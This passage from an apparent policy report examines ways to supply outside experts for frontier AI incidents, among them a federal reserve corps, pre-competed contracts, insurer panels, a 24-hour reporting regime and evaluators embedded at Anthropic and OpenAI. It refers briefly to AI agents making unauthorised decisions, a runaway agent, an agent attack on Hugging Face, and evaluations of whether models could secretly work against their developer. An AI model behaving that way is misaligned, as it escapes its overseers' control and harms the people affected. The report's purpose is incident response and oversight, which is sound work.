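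Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants, who may come from AI companies. Those who work only when called can remain appointed indefinitely, and those who waive federal pay can keep their normal salary. However, they may not fill in during staff shortages or do work that the agency's regular employees perform. CAISI already employs evaluators, so it might find it harder to appoint an outside evaluator than an agency with no AI team would.

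Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One exception covers any "critical hiring need" but lasts only 30 days and can be extended once, for another 30. Another allows university faculty to serve up to 130 working days a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, could add an exception for AI crises without waiting for Congress, although it could not offer much more pay.

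According to the study's executive summary, even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months. That figure comes from guidance on personnel exchanges by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, and the same guidance suggests that Schedule A takes about as long. But O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could use the critical-need exception in days or a couple of weeks, so three to six months is normal practice, and an agency that made hiring a priority could probably be quicker. It would then have to give the expert a badge, a computer and access to its systems, which normally takes a few more weeks.

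### Clearances, shares and reluctant employers

Quick hiring achieves little if the expert then has to wait for a security clearance. A Secret clearance generally takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours.

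Interim clearances can save several months. One interviewee reported that the Defense Department had recently begun issuing them in days or weeks. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies may also take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another agency granted, so even people who are already cleared can arrive late.

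Citizenship requirements rule out many experts before any investigation starts. According to a White House report cited in the study, 59% of people who earned AI-related doctorates at American institutions in 2022 were not US citizens. Some may have become citizens since, and agencies can sometimes give foreigners limited access. O'Brien and colleagues left the question of non-citizens to future research, so their proposals do little for a large part of the workforce.

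At the time of the study, agencies also often disqualified applicants who had used illegal drugs in the previous 365 days, including marijuana that was legal in their state. Some were more lenient than others about older use. The study recommends shorter disqualification periods and more consistent waivers for critical experts. Federal law prevents agencies from granting security clearances to current unlawful users, so a waiver could not help them.

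Company shares create a different problem. Criminal law bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Shares can create a conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even if he or she cannot sell them yet, and few people would give up valuable shares for two weeks of government work.

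A special government employee is someone an agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year. This status relaxes some of the conflict-of-interest rules and allows the person to collect a company salary while working for the government. But the criminal prohibition still applies, so an employee of a developer could not normally join a federal investigation of that developer. A rival's employee might also have a conflict if the outcome would affect the rival's business. The agency can grant a waiver or keep the expert away from particular information and decisions, but it has to consider each case.

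The rules still restrict experts after they leave. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. MIT's lawyers read this to mean that staff who return to the university cannot work on the same matter. A safety researcher could reasonably worry that a short deployment would interfere with years of later work.

Employers may also refuse to release staff whom they need during a crisis. One expert told the researchers that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice. A company whose model was involved may be more willing to help, because doing so could limit the damage to its reputation. An agency should therefore be somewhat cautious about an unusually generous offer from such a company.

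How much security clearances matter depends on the incident. Three of the study's seven scenarios begin with classified information or systems. The other four begin at a company or on private infrastructure, though responders might still need to see classified intelligence. METR and Redwood's researchers worked on OpenAI's records and presumably needed no clearance. A roster for both kinds of incident would lose useful people if it required everyone to have a clearance.

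### How the reserve corps would work

The proposed corps would draw its members from companies, research centres, universities, non-profits and independent researchers. A dedicated office would recruit people by skill, apply for their security clearances immediately and check them for conflicts of interest. Members would keep their normal jobs until the office called them up to serve for a short period as special government employees.

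O'Brien and colleagues compare four possible hosts but do not choose between them.

| Host | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige; earlier experience with technology teams | Little operational capacity; vulnerable to a change of administration |
| Energy Department | Many scientists; long experience of working with outsiders | Emergency response is not its main job |
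| Department of Homeland Security | Emergency powers; runs the Surge Capacity Force | Other priorities; a reputation that puts off some AI researchers |
| NIST | Home of CAISI, which understands AI models | Small staff, heavy workload and little crisis experience |

The case for NIST running the reserve has improved since the study, because CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations and signed testing agreements with developers. But CAISI has only about 20 people and would need many more to run a reserve. The America First Policy Institute points out in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that CAISI lacks a basis in statute and appropriate funding, so a future administration could easily cut it.

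Members would receive ordinary federal pay during a deployment, unless Congress allowed more. The study recommends that policymakers encourage employers to make up some or all of the difference between that and members' usual salaries. Exercises might take place twice a year, perhaps alongside major AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge, because members come from different organisations and have rarely worked together.

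Money for the corps would come from a dedicated appropriation, payments by agencies that borrowed members and, in a declared emergency, perhaps disaster funds. The study doesn't estimate the total cost, but its figures allow a rough calculation. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million. The highest base salary on the general federal scale was about $163,000 in 2025, or $627 per working day. At that rate, sending 50 people for 20 working days would cost about $627,000 in pay. The office, exercises and travel would add to this, but the corps could still be cheap by federal standards.

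Its low cost would not protect the AI corps from neglect. During the Cold War, the government created the National Defense Executive Reserve, a standby list of volunteers, mostly from industry, who would take government posts in a national emergency. The government never activated it. A 1983 audit found few members, inconsistent training, minimal funding and vague job assignments, and the reserve became defunct after the Cold War. O'Brien and colleagues mention this history only in an appendix, but it is highly relevant to their main proposal. The AI corps would improve on the older reserve by recruiting for particular skills and holding regular exercises, as long as funding for them continued.

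The study also leaves the activation rules to future legislation. A corps that could deploy only in a declared national emergency might miss most AI incidents, as Michigan's cyber volunteers once missed smaller attacks.

### Zero-hour and pre-competed contracts

The government could get some of the same benefits without a corps. Under a zero-hour arrangement, an agency could complete an expert's clearance and paperwork in advance but pay only for hours worked. Intermittent consultant appointments can already work this way. The corps would in effect combine many such appointments with a central office and joint exercises.

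With a pre-competed contract, the agency chooses several companies before a crisis and agrees on general terms with each. It later asks them to compete for a particular job, known as a task order. FEMA uses contracts agreed in advance to buy goods and services after disasters. Setting up such a contract usually takes at least several months. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that an order could then take weeks, or at most one to two months. Although that is quick for federal procurement, it is slow for an incident, and a three-week order would bring in experts later than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

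Agencies might move faster by redirecting specialists who already work for them under contract. These contractors have clearances and accounts, and one interviewee said many contracts allow such changes. But the large government-wide technology contract that the researchers examined seems intended for everyday computing services, so its suppliers may not have people who can investigate a frontier model. In an urgent case, an agency can also limit competition for a new contract, although other procurement rules might still delay it.

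| | Reserve corps | Zero-hour contract | Pre-competed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | Individual | Individual or employer | Companies |
| Clearance before a crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agency arranges it |
| Conflict rules | Those for special government employees | Mainly rules on the contractor's interests | Mainly rules on the contractor's interests |
| Employer's reason to release staff | Goodwill and possibly a legal duty | Payment, if the employer signs | Payment |
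| Joint exercises | Planned | If the contract includes them | If the contract includes them |
| Likely delay after a call | Activation and release | Release | Task order |

As in the EU's cyber reserve, paying employers gives them a reason to release staff. Contractors' staff can also generally keep their shares, since most of the conflict rules for federal employees do not apply to them. But an agency must still prevent companies from gaining an unfair advantage through the work, and hiring a developer's shareholders as contractors does not make them more impartial.

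Contractors are also not allowed to make decisions for the government. They can diagnose a fault or recommend a shutdown, but an official must decide whether to accept the advice, so the agency needs some experts of its own who can recognise a bad recommendation. Any form of surge may reduce the number of permanent staff an agency needs, but it can't replace them all.

### An example with 200 experts

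Advance clearance can make a very large difference. Suppose a roster has 200 specialists, all US citizens, and the government wants experts within a week of an incident at a large developer that employs 60 of them. Those 60 may know the system best and can help as company staff, but their financial interests would normally prevent them from working on the case for the government, which leaves 140 candidates.

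Suppose 15% of the 140 already have a usable clearance from other work, and 90% would have one if the roster's operator had arranged clearances in advance, with the rest still waiting or rejected. Suppose also that employers release 40% of the people with clearances.

| People remaining | No advance clearance | Advance clearance |
|---|---|---|
| On the roster | 200 | 200 |
| Not employed by the developer | 140 | 140 |
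| With a usable clearance | 21 | 126 |
| Released by their employer | 8 | 50 |

Advance clearance multiplies the number of people who can go by six. The largest remaining loss is then the 76 people with clearances whose employers don't release them. Doubling the release rate to 80% would raise the total from 8 to 17 without advance clearance, and from 50 to 101 with it. If most incidents require clearances, the operator should therefore arrange those first, then work on getting employers to release more people.

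Another difficulty is that the developer may refuse to let rivals' employees examine its model, which the average release rate doesn't take into account. Suppose that 80 of the 140 work for rival developers, which release a fifth of their staff, and the other 60 work elsewhere and two-thirds of them can go. The average is still 40%, but excluding the rivals' employees reduces the final totals to 6 without advance clearance and 36 with it. If a tenth of these people can carry out a root-cause investigation, the group of 36 should include three or four, while the group of six has about an even chance of including none.

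These shares are all invented, and they may not be independent. People who already have clearances often work at federally funded research centres, which may release them more readily, so the estimate of eight could be too low. If the experts do not need to see classified information, 56 people can go with or without advance clearance, and a roster that had accepted non-citizens could probably send more.

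### What the corps would leave unsolved

The corps would remove most of the wait for clearances, as long as members stayed eligible, but some delays between agencies would remain. For example, a member whose clearance came through the Energy Department might still have to wait before working at the Defense Department. The host could reduce this risk by getting agencies to agree in advance to accept one another's clearances, and could use exercises to test whether they did.

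Funding is a harder problem, because Congress has not provided the money the proposal depends on. An AI corps could go unfunded, as the State Department's civilian reserve did. OPM could create a hiring exception and an agency could start a small programme from its existing budget, but clearances and exercises would then compete for money with the agency's other work each year. A deployment fund would help, since borrowing agencies might hesitate to request experts if they had to find the money during a crisis.

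O'Brien and colleagues briefly suggest giving corps members employment protections similar to those of military reservists, whose employers generally have to give them leave and take them back afterwards. This might make it considerably easier for the corps to get members released by their employers, and it would be much stronger than the other incentives they suggest for employers, such as public recognition or tax relief. Congress would have to pass a law, as a federal agency could hardly impose this duty on private companies by itself.

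Even then, the law would mainly help people who wanted to deploy, and some might stay at work because leaving could harm their careers. The government would also have to decide whether to insist on deployment when several developers needed their staff for urgent safety work, because taking those people could make another incident more likely.

Joining the corps would not give an expert access to a developer's model. The scenarios mostly assume that the government can get access through legal orders or the company's cooperation. Federal status might make a developer more cooperative, but members could still face the limits that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood unless a law or an existing agreement guaranteed access.

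### Congress and the agencies since 2025

Neither Congress nor any agency appears to have created the corps by late November 2026. The closest proposal, the BRIDGE AI Act, had only been introduced. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill would have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, run a pilot programme to bring in specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies. This would open a route for private-sector experts, whom personnel exchanges exclude. But the article mentions no standby list or advance clearance, and it does not include non-profits such as METR among the sources of specialists. A pilot that placed people at CISA for a year could help with an incident without creating a reserve.

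Another bill would address the study's recommendation to find out what expertise the government already has. The CISA Securing AI Task Force Act would give CISA a year after enactment to form a group from its own staff, whose duties would include identifying gaps in the workforce, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The inventory would cover less than the study recommends, because a crisis could also involve the Energy or Defense departments.

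Congress has also considered more money for CAISI, one of the possible hosts. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre's duties would include evaluating AI systems and writing voluntary guidelines. Even a small part of that sum could pay for a 200-person roster, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money and CAISI would have to choose to spend it on one. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has been seeking experts for projects such as testing models for weaknesses. These extra evaluators would be useful in a crisis, but hiring them does not create a reserve.

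Other bills would increase the demand for experts. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced alongside the BRIDGE AI Act, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including some involving AI. Its members would have to vote before opening an investigation, so the board would be better suited to finding causes afterwards than to helping in the first few days. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Someone in the government would have to assess those reports.

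In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the National Security Agency, whose staff already have clearances, examine powerful models before release. This would give some officials experience with a model before anything went wrong. But the agency would need enough specialists to complete each review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and an incident during that period could require the same people.

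## Other proposed ways to bring in outside experts

The reserve corps would depend on Congress for its legal protections and much of its money. Other proposals would have a developer, an insurer or a government agency call in experts, or would place outside experts inside the company before anything goes wrong. Most have not been put into practice, and their supporters argue largely by analogy with fields such as cyber insurance, nuclear power and banking. None relies on an existing roster of AI safety experts. The closest equivalent is the short list of organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted as evaluators.

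### Experts called by the developer

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) apply the four phases of China's emergency planning (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery) to the companies that build the most capable models. For the response phase, they suggest that a company in trouble "might be able to call upon pre-vetted external experts" from government or independent organisations, who would help patch the model quickly or advise on the response.

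The proposal to call in outside experts is a single sentence in a paper about prevention by Zhang and colleagues, who compare their subject to fire safety and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Their summary of measures for the response phase lists fixing the model, restricting access to it and reporting the incident, but leaves out the experts. Under the proposal, the company would call in the experts, but it is unclear who would vet them, pay them or be liable for their mistakes. Vetting matters most, because a company that did its own could choose people unlikely to embarrass it, while a government might approve people whom the company would refuse to admit.

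A developer could settle these points in a frontier safety policy, the paper's main proposal. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. The policy can also include plans for emergencies. There the developer could name the outside bodies it would call, the records they would see and the terms of payment. It could also promise to call them when a test revealed a dangerous capability, before anyone was harmed.

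But developers can abandon voluntary policies. Twenty companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A company could also drop a promise to admit outside experts, and would be most likely to do so when it had something to hide.

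A legal duty would be harder to drop. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends that developers show they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system. A regulator could require a signed agreement with outside experts as part of the evidence. Even then, the design would help only when the developer knew about the incident and wanted assistance, so the moderators of the German wiki could not have used it.

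### An insurer's hotline and panel

A company with cyber insurance can often call its insurer at any hour after a break-in. The insurer activates a panel of pre-approved lawyers, known as breach coaches, who bring in forensic investigators and public relations firms at rates and on service terms the insurer has agreed beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar panels for incidents involving AI agents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if this market grew. His co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers, though not all endorse every claim.

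An insurer's panel would remove much of the brokering that delays a humanitarian deployment. The policyholder makes one call, and the insurer already has the contracts and money in place. The insurer also has a financial incentive to respond quickly, because limiting the loss reduces the claim it has to pay.

The insurers lack people with the right technical skills. Lawyers and publicists can already handle a defamation suit or a data leak, but they can't stop an agent that is making unauthorised decisions. That requires someone who can find the fault, isolate the system and return it to a safe state. Trout and colleagues call this technical capability "nascent". They expect specialised firms to appear or existing cyber response firms to learn the work, and they want insurers to encourage this where no such firms exist. An insurer that opened a hotline now might therefore have a well-organised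 panel with few people on it who understood AI agents.

The responders would work mainly with the policyholder's systems. Insurers could require policyholders to log an agent's actions and record each change to its software, so the experts would have evidence to examine. Most companies build their agents on a foundation model, a general-purpose model supplied by a large developer. An investigator could run the same prompts on the model alone to find out whether the fault lay in that model or in the company's additions. An ordinary customer account might be enough for this test. Studying the model's internal workings would require the developer's permission, and Trout and colleagues expect developers to worry about trade secrets and security.

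The policy might not cover an incident caused by the foundation model. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead many customers to file claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. The exclusion is sensible for an insurer trying to stay solvent, but it could leave customers without help when they particularly need a model specialist.

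Responders could also run out. If a panel has 60 technical experts and each incident needs four of them, it can handle 15 incidents at a time. Suppose 1,000 policyholders use the same model and a defect leads 3% of them to call on the same day. Half of the 30 callers will have to wait. These numbers are invented, but ordinary cyber panels have the same problem when many customers use the same software.

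Many businesses also don't know whether their insurance covers AI incidents. According to Trout and colleagues, most AI risk currently falls under general cyber and liability policies that don't mention it or account for it in their premiums, and insurers have begun to add exclusions. A volunteer-run website probably has no policy. Insurance could work well for routine failures at companies that buy it, but someone else would have to help the rest.

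### An agency that must hear within 24 hours

Ortega (2025) proposes a much larger role for the government in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, written at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

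For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then discover that someone is using it to learn how to attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no attack had succeeded, perhaps through a phone line staffed day and night. This threshold is much lower than Michigan's former requirement that an emergency be declared before its volunteers could be deployed.

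Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, since a vague case has fewer claims that an event could weaken. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before the model is released. The agency would then need experts well before any incident.

Once notified, the agency could coordinate containment, for instance by bringing together electricity companies and other parts of government. After the immediate danger passed, it could investigate the cause. Ortega would give it the developer's documents, extensive access for testing the model and some access to its internal workings. The agency could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. METR and Redwood's researchers had none of these powers at OpenAI.

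Ortega defends each part by pointing to an American industry that already does something similar. Nuclear operators must report events within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes. The aviation regulator closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. These examples show that companies can meet short deadlines and that an agency can act on what they report. They are weaker evidence that an agency could contain an AI incident, because a nuclear regulator employs engineers who understand reactors, while CAISI has few staff.

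The proposal's short deadlines are less original than the power it would give the agency to lead the response and enter the company. California already requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Zhang and colleagues note. The agency's new power would increase demand for experts, whom a roster could supply. The developer's report would be a natural trigger for activating the roster.

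The attack on Hugging Face shows two limits of the proposal. First, it covers only models that a developer has released to the public, but most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased one. Ortega says the same approach could in principle extend to models used inside a company. Second, the 24 hours begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline would not help if an agent's behaviour went unnoticed for weeks.

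### Evaluators inside the company

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun something that looks similar. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Unlike the nuclear plants, however, the AI companies choose their own evaluators.

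Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

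Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but subject to redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

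Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. An evaluator brought in during an emergency would have less time to bargain, which is a good reason to settle publication rights beforehand.

thezvi quotes the terms of OpenAI's four November agreements at length:

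| Organisation | Task | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A second, broader assessment of monitoring is not yet agreed |
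| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has presented the agreements as a first phase and may widen them later, but an evaluator who needed wider access during an incident would have to ask for it.

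Under the Apollo agreement, Apollo may not publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say that it refused. This clause could matter a good deal in an investigation, because staff often know things that are never logged, such as a misunderstanding with a contractor, and the clause would make that information harder to report.

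Neither company designed its programme mainly for emergencies, but METR's team at Anthropic could start work on an incident within the hour because its members have accounts, know the staff and have signed the necessary agreements. They could search the records themselves instead of relying on transcripts picked by the company. METR's present assessment at OpenAI covers only the agreed training run, so it would not include an incident elsewhere. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents too, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

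Evaluators working inside a company also find it harder to get extra help. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team is sealed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six evaluators could not simply bring in ten more people from METR. They would also struggle to find out whether a colleague at OpenAI had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic could agree on a few named reserves at METR and complete their paperwork now. This would attach a small roster to a standing team, as humanitarian agencies already do.

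### Help from other countries

An incident in one country may involve a model developed in another and running on computers in a third. The Future Society reports that most participants in the December 2025 meeting therefore wanted shared international arrangements. Its account of the meeting presents ideas that drew notable support, but not necessarily consensus.

Participants concluded that response capacity often exists "on paper only". Organisations write plans without testing them, and staff forget their training or new models make it obsolete. The report recommends regular exercises, as in aviation and nuclear power, and says regulators should hire specialists or engage outside technical advisers. It also recommends that the AI safety institutes, government bodies in several countries that test models, agree on common ways to share information for containing and recovering from incidents.

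It does not propose an international roster. Countries could staff one with experts from the institutes, paid by the lending government, much as standby partners lend experts to the UN. But developers give the institutes access voluntarily, and the institutes mostly have no power to compel anyone. A British evaluator lent to Brazil after an incident there would still need an American developer's consent.

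Nobody has settled when such a request would be justified either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It recommends clearer escalation rules, regular training exercises and closer international coordination. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) has since matched three severity classes to particular scenarios so that the response can be proportionate. If several governments adopted the same classes, they could agree in advance to release their experts for incidents of a given class.

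Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argues that international organisations can use their own procedures in a crisis without waiting for states to agree, so they might not need a treaty. It suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Such procedures could put the right officials in touch within hours, but they would not give an investigator a right to see a company's records.

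### How the designs differ

The table shows what the proposals and agreements settle. They are weakest on liability, because the proposals mainly cover the liability of developers and insurers and include little about the liability of an expert whose advice makes an incident worse.

| Design | Who triggers it | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | Access | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer calls vetted experts | Developer | Not settled | Not settled | Whatever the developer grants | Not settled |
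| Insurer's panel | Policyholder | Insurer approves the panel | Insurer, presumably out of premiums | Policyholder's systems and logs | Policy covers certain losses; responders' own liability presumably depends on their contracts |
| 24-hour regime | Developer reports, agency decides | Agency | Presumably the government | Documents, testing and some internal access, by law | Developer must make the fixes; experts' liability not settled |
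| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, as they are already there | Developer | Developer or the evaluators' donors | Close to an employee's for METR at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Binding agreements; liability for mistakes unclear |
| International help | A government or institute, once thresholds exist | Not settled | Not settled | Shared information, with the developer's consent for anything more | Not settled |

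The 24-hour regime is the only one of the five that would give outsiders a right of access even if the developer objected. It would also need new legislation. The embedded evaluators didn't, which helps explain why they were working within five weeks of Amodei's pledge.

### Whether experts paid by the company can be independent

An investigator who depends on a company for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition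 Accenture would not meet.

Investigators could take their money from sources other than the developers, as METR does. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have still given METR access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. METR also needs the companies' permission, and few organisations can afford to work without a fee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a computer scientist at Brown University as saying that the field needs "a viable business model". A levy on developers, paid into a fund they did not control, would separate the payment from the choice of investigator, but someone would have to enforce it.

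Insurer funding creates a different bias. If the policy excludes faults in the foundation model, an investigator on the insurer's panel can save the insurer a large payment by blaming the model. The policyholder's lawyers may prefer no written record. Trout and colleagues report that companies have suppressed forensic findings after cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and they see no reason to expect better with AI. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim. The report would inform the insurer, but not necessarily the public or other victims.

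Responders' independence from the developer matters more for some tasks than for others. A developer that pays someone to shut down a runaway agent wants the same result as everybody else, so it makes little sense to delay containment to find an impartial expert. The developer's interests diverge from everybody else's when someone has to decide what caused the incident, whether the company ignored warnings and whether it can safely restart. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the developer will have the evidence first but will also be under strong commercial and political pressure to reach a hasty conclusion. Responders paid by the company could therefore handle the first days, provided they preserved the evidence for people the company had not chosen.

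### Whether companies will admit rivals' staff

Anthropic withholds the design of its models even from METR. Clubic reports that the company fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share the design after an internal review when the stakes justify it. If a developer is this cautious with a non-profit, it is very unlikely to show the same material to an OpenAI or Google employee. A roster made up largely of developers' staff could therefore be almost unusable at the companies where incidents happen.

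The objection is much weaker against independent organisations. The four competing developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) all trusted the same outsiders with internal information. METR stated that the developers had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But the developers had time to negotiate, and might be warier in the week after an embarrassing incident.

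Much of the work also doesn't require knowing secrets about a model's design. An expert can help a victim revoke credentials or read its logs without learning anything useful to a competitor. Employees of rival companies could do this work, or give general advice by telephone, while independent investigators handled the model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed to share information about risks with each other.

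Antitrust law may discourage this kind of help, because competitors can break it by exchanging commercial information. The Future Society recommends "safe harbours", exemptions that would let companies share details of incidents, near misses and fixes. An exemption would be useful to any roster that included developers' staff because it would remove one reason for companies to refuse, but it would not make them more willing to reveal how they train their models.

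### Whether the pool is large enough

AI evaluators are starting to appear on more than one list, as experts on humanitarian rosters do. Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Faculty as evaluators, and OpenAI has named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, so METR is already on both lists. A government agency or insurer starting its own list would probably begin by calling METR too.

Estimates of the total pool of experts are poor. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's figure of fewer than 200 people working specifically on AI safety. O'Brien and colleagues described hundreds of safety and security researchers at the large developers alone, so the documentary's figure is either too low or uses a much narrower definition. The number of people who could investigate an incident and whom a developer would admit is certainly smaller than either estimate.

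In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is right about auditing a whole company, because six people couldn't keep up with the reading. Investigating one incident is a smaller job, and three researchers learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days. But the same six people can't do both at once, so an incident would interrupt the audit.

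The designs differ in the experts they need. An insurer's panel needs engineers who know how businesses set up their agents, and existing cyber response firms could train them. Diagnosing a frontier model requires much rarer skills. Funding should enlarge both groups over time, and Accenture can hire faster than a small non-profit. In the short run, though, new employers may recruit from METR and Apollo, which would lengthen the lists without increasing the number of experts. The operators would do better to share one record of who is available and agree on which incidents take priority.

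### What exercises could check

RAND already runs simulations in which participants play senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. The Future Society's *AI security policy* describes work with American officials and their transatlantic counterparts to test how existing AI laws would cope with a national security crisis. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge. To compare ways of supplying experts, an exercise would also have to test practical steps, such as whether an expert can log in.

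An organiser could test each kind of responder with unannounced calls, measuring the time from the victim's or developer's call until a qualified person has working access to the relevant logs. An insurer might answer within a minute but have nobody who understands the agent. An embedded evaluator might have access immediately but lack permission to examine the system involved. A dozen calls would probably reveal the worst delays.

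Testing the quality of an investigation is harder but feasible. A developer could plant a fault in an isolated test model, add a staff decision that made it worse, and give several teams the same records. The organiser could then see which teams found the fault, which reported the bad decision, and what the developer tried to redact. If teams paid by the developer consistently left out the bad decision, that would be good evidence for the objection about independence. Reports that included it would be weaker evidence against the objection, because everyone would know that no real contract or reputation was at risk.

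The objection about the size of the pool is the easiest to test. Two developers could announce simulated incidents on the same morning, and each operator could try to fill its requests from its own list. The organiser would count how many different people agreed to come, how many received more than one call, and how many the developers turned away. The test would take a few days of staff time, and the operators could run it before signing any new contracts.
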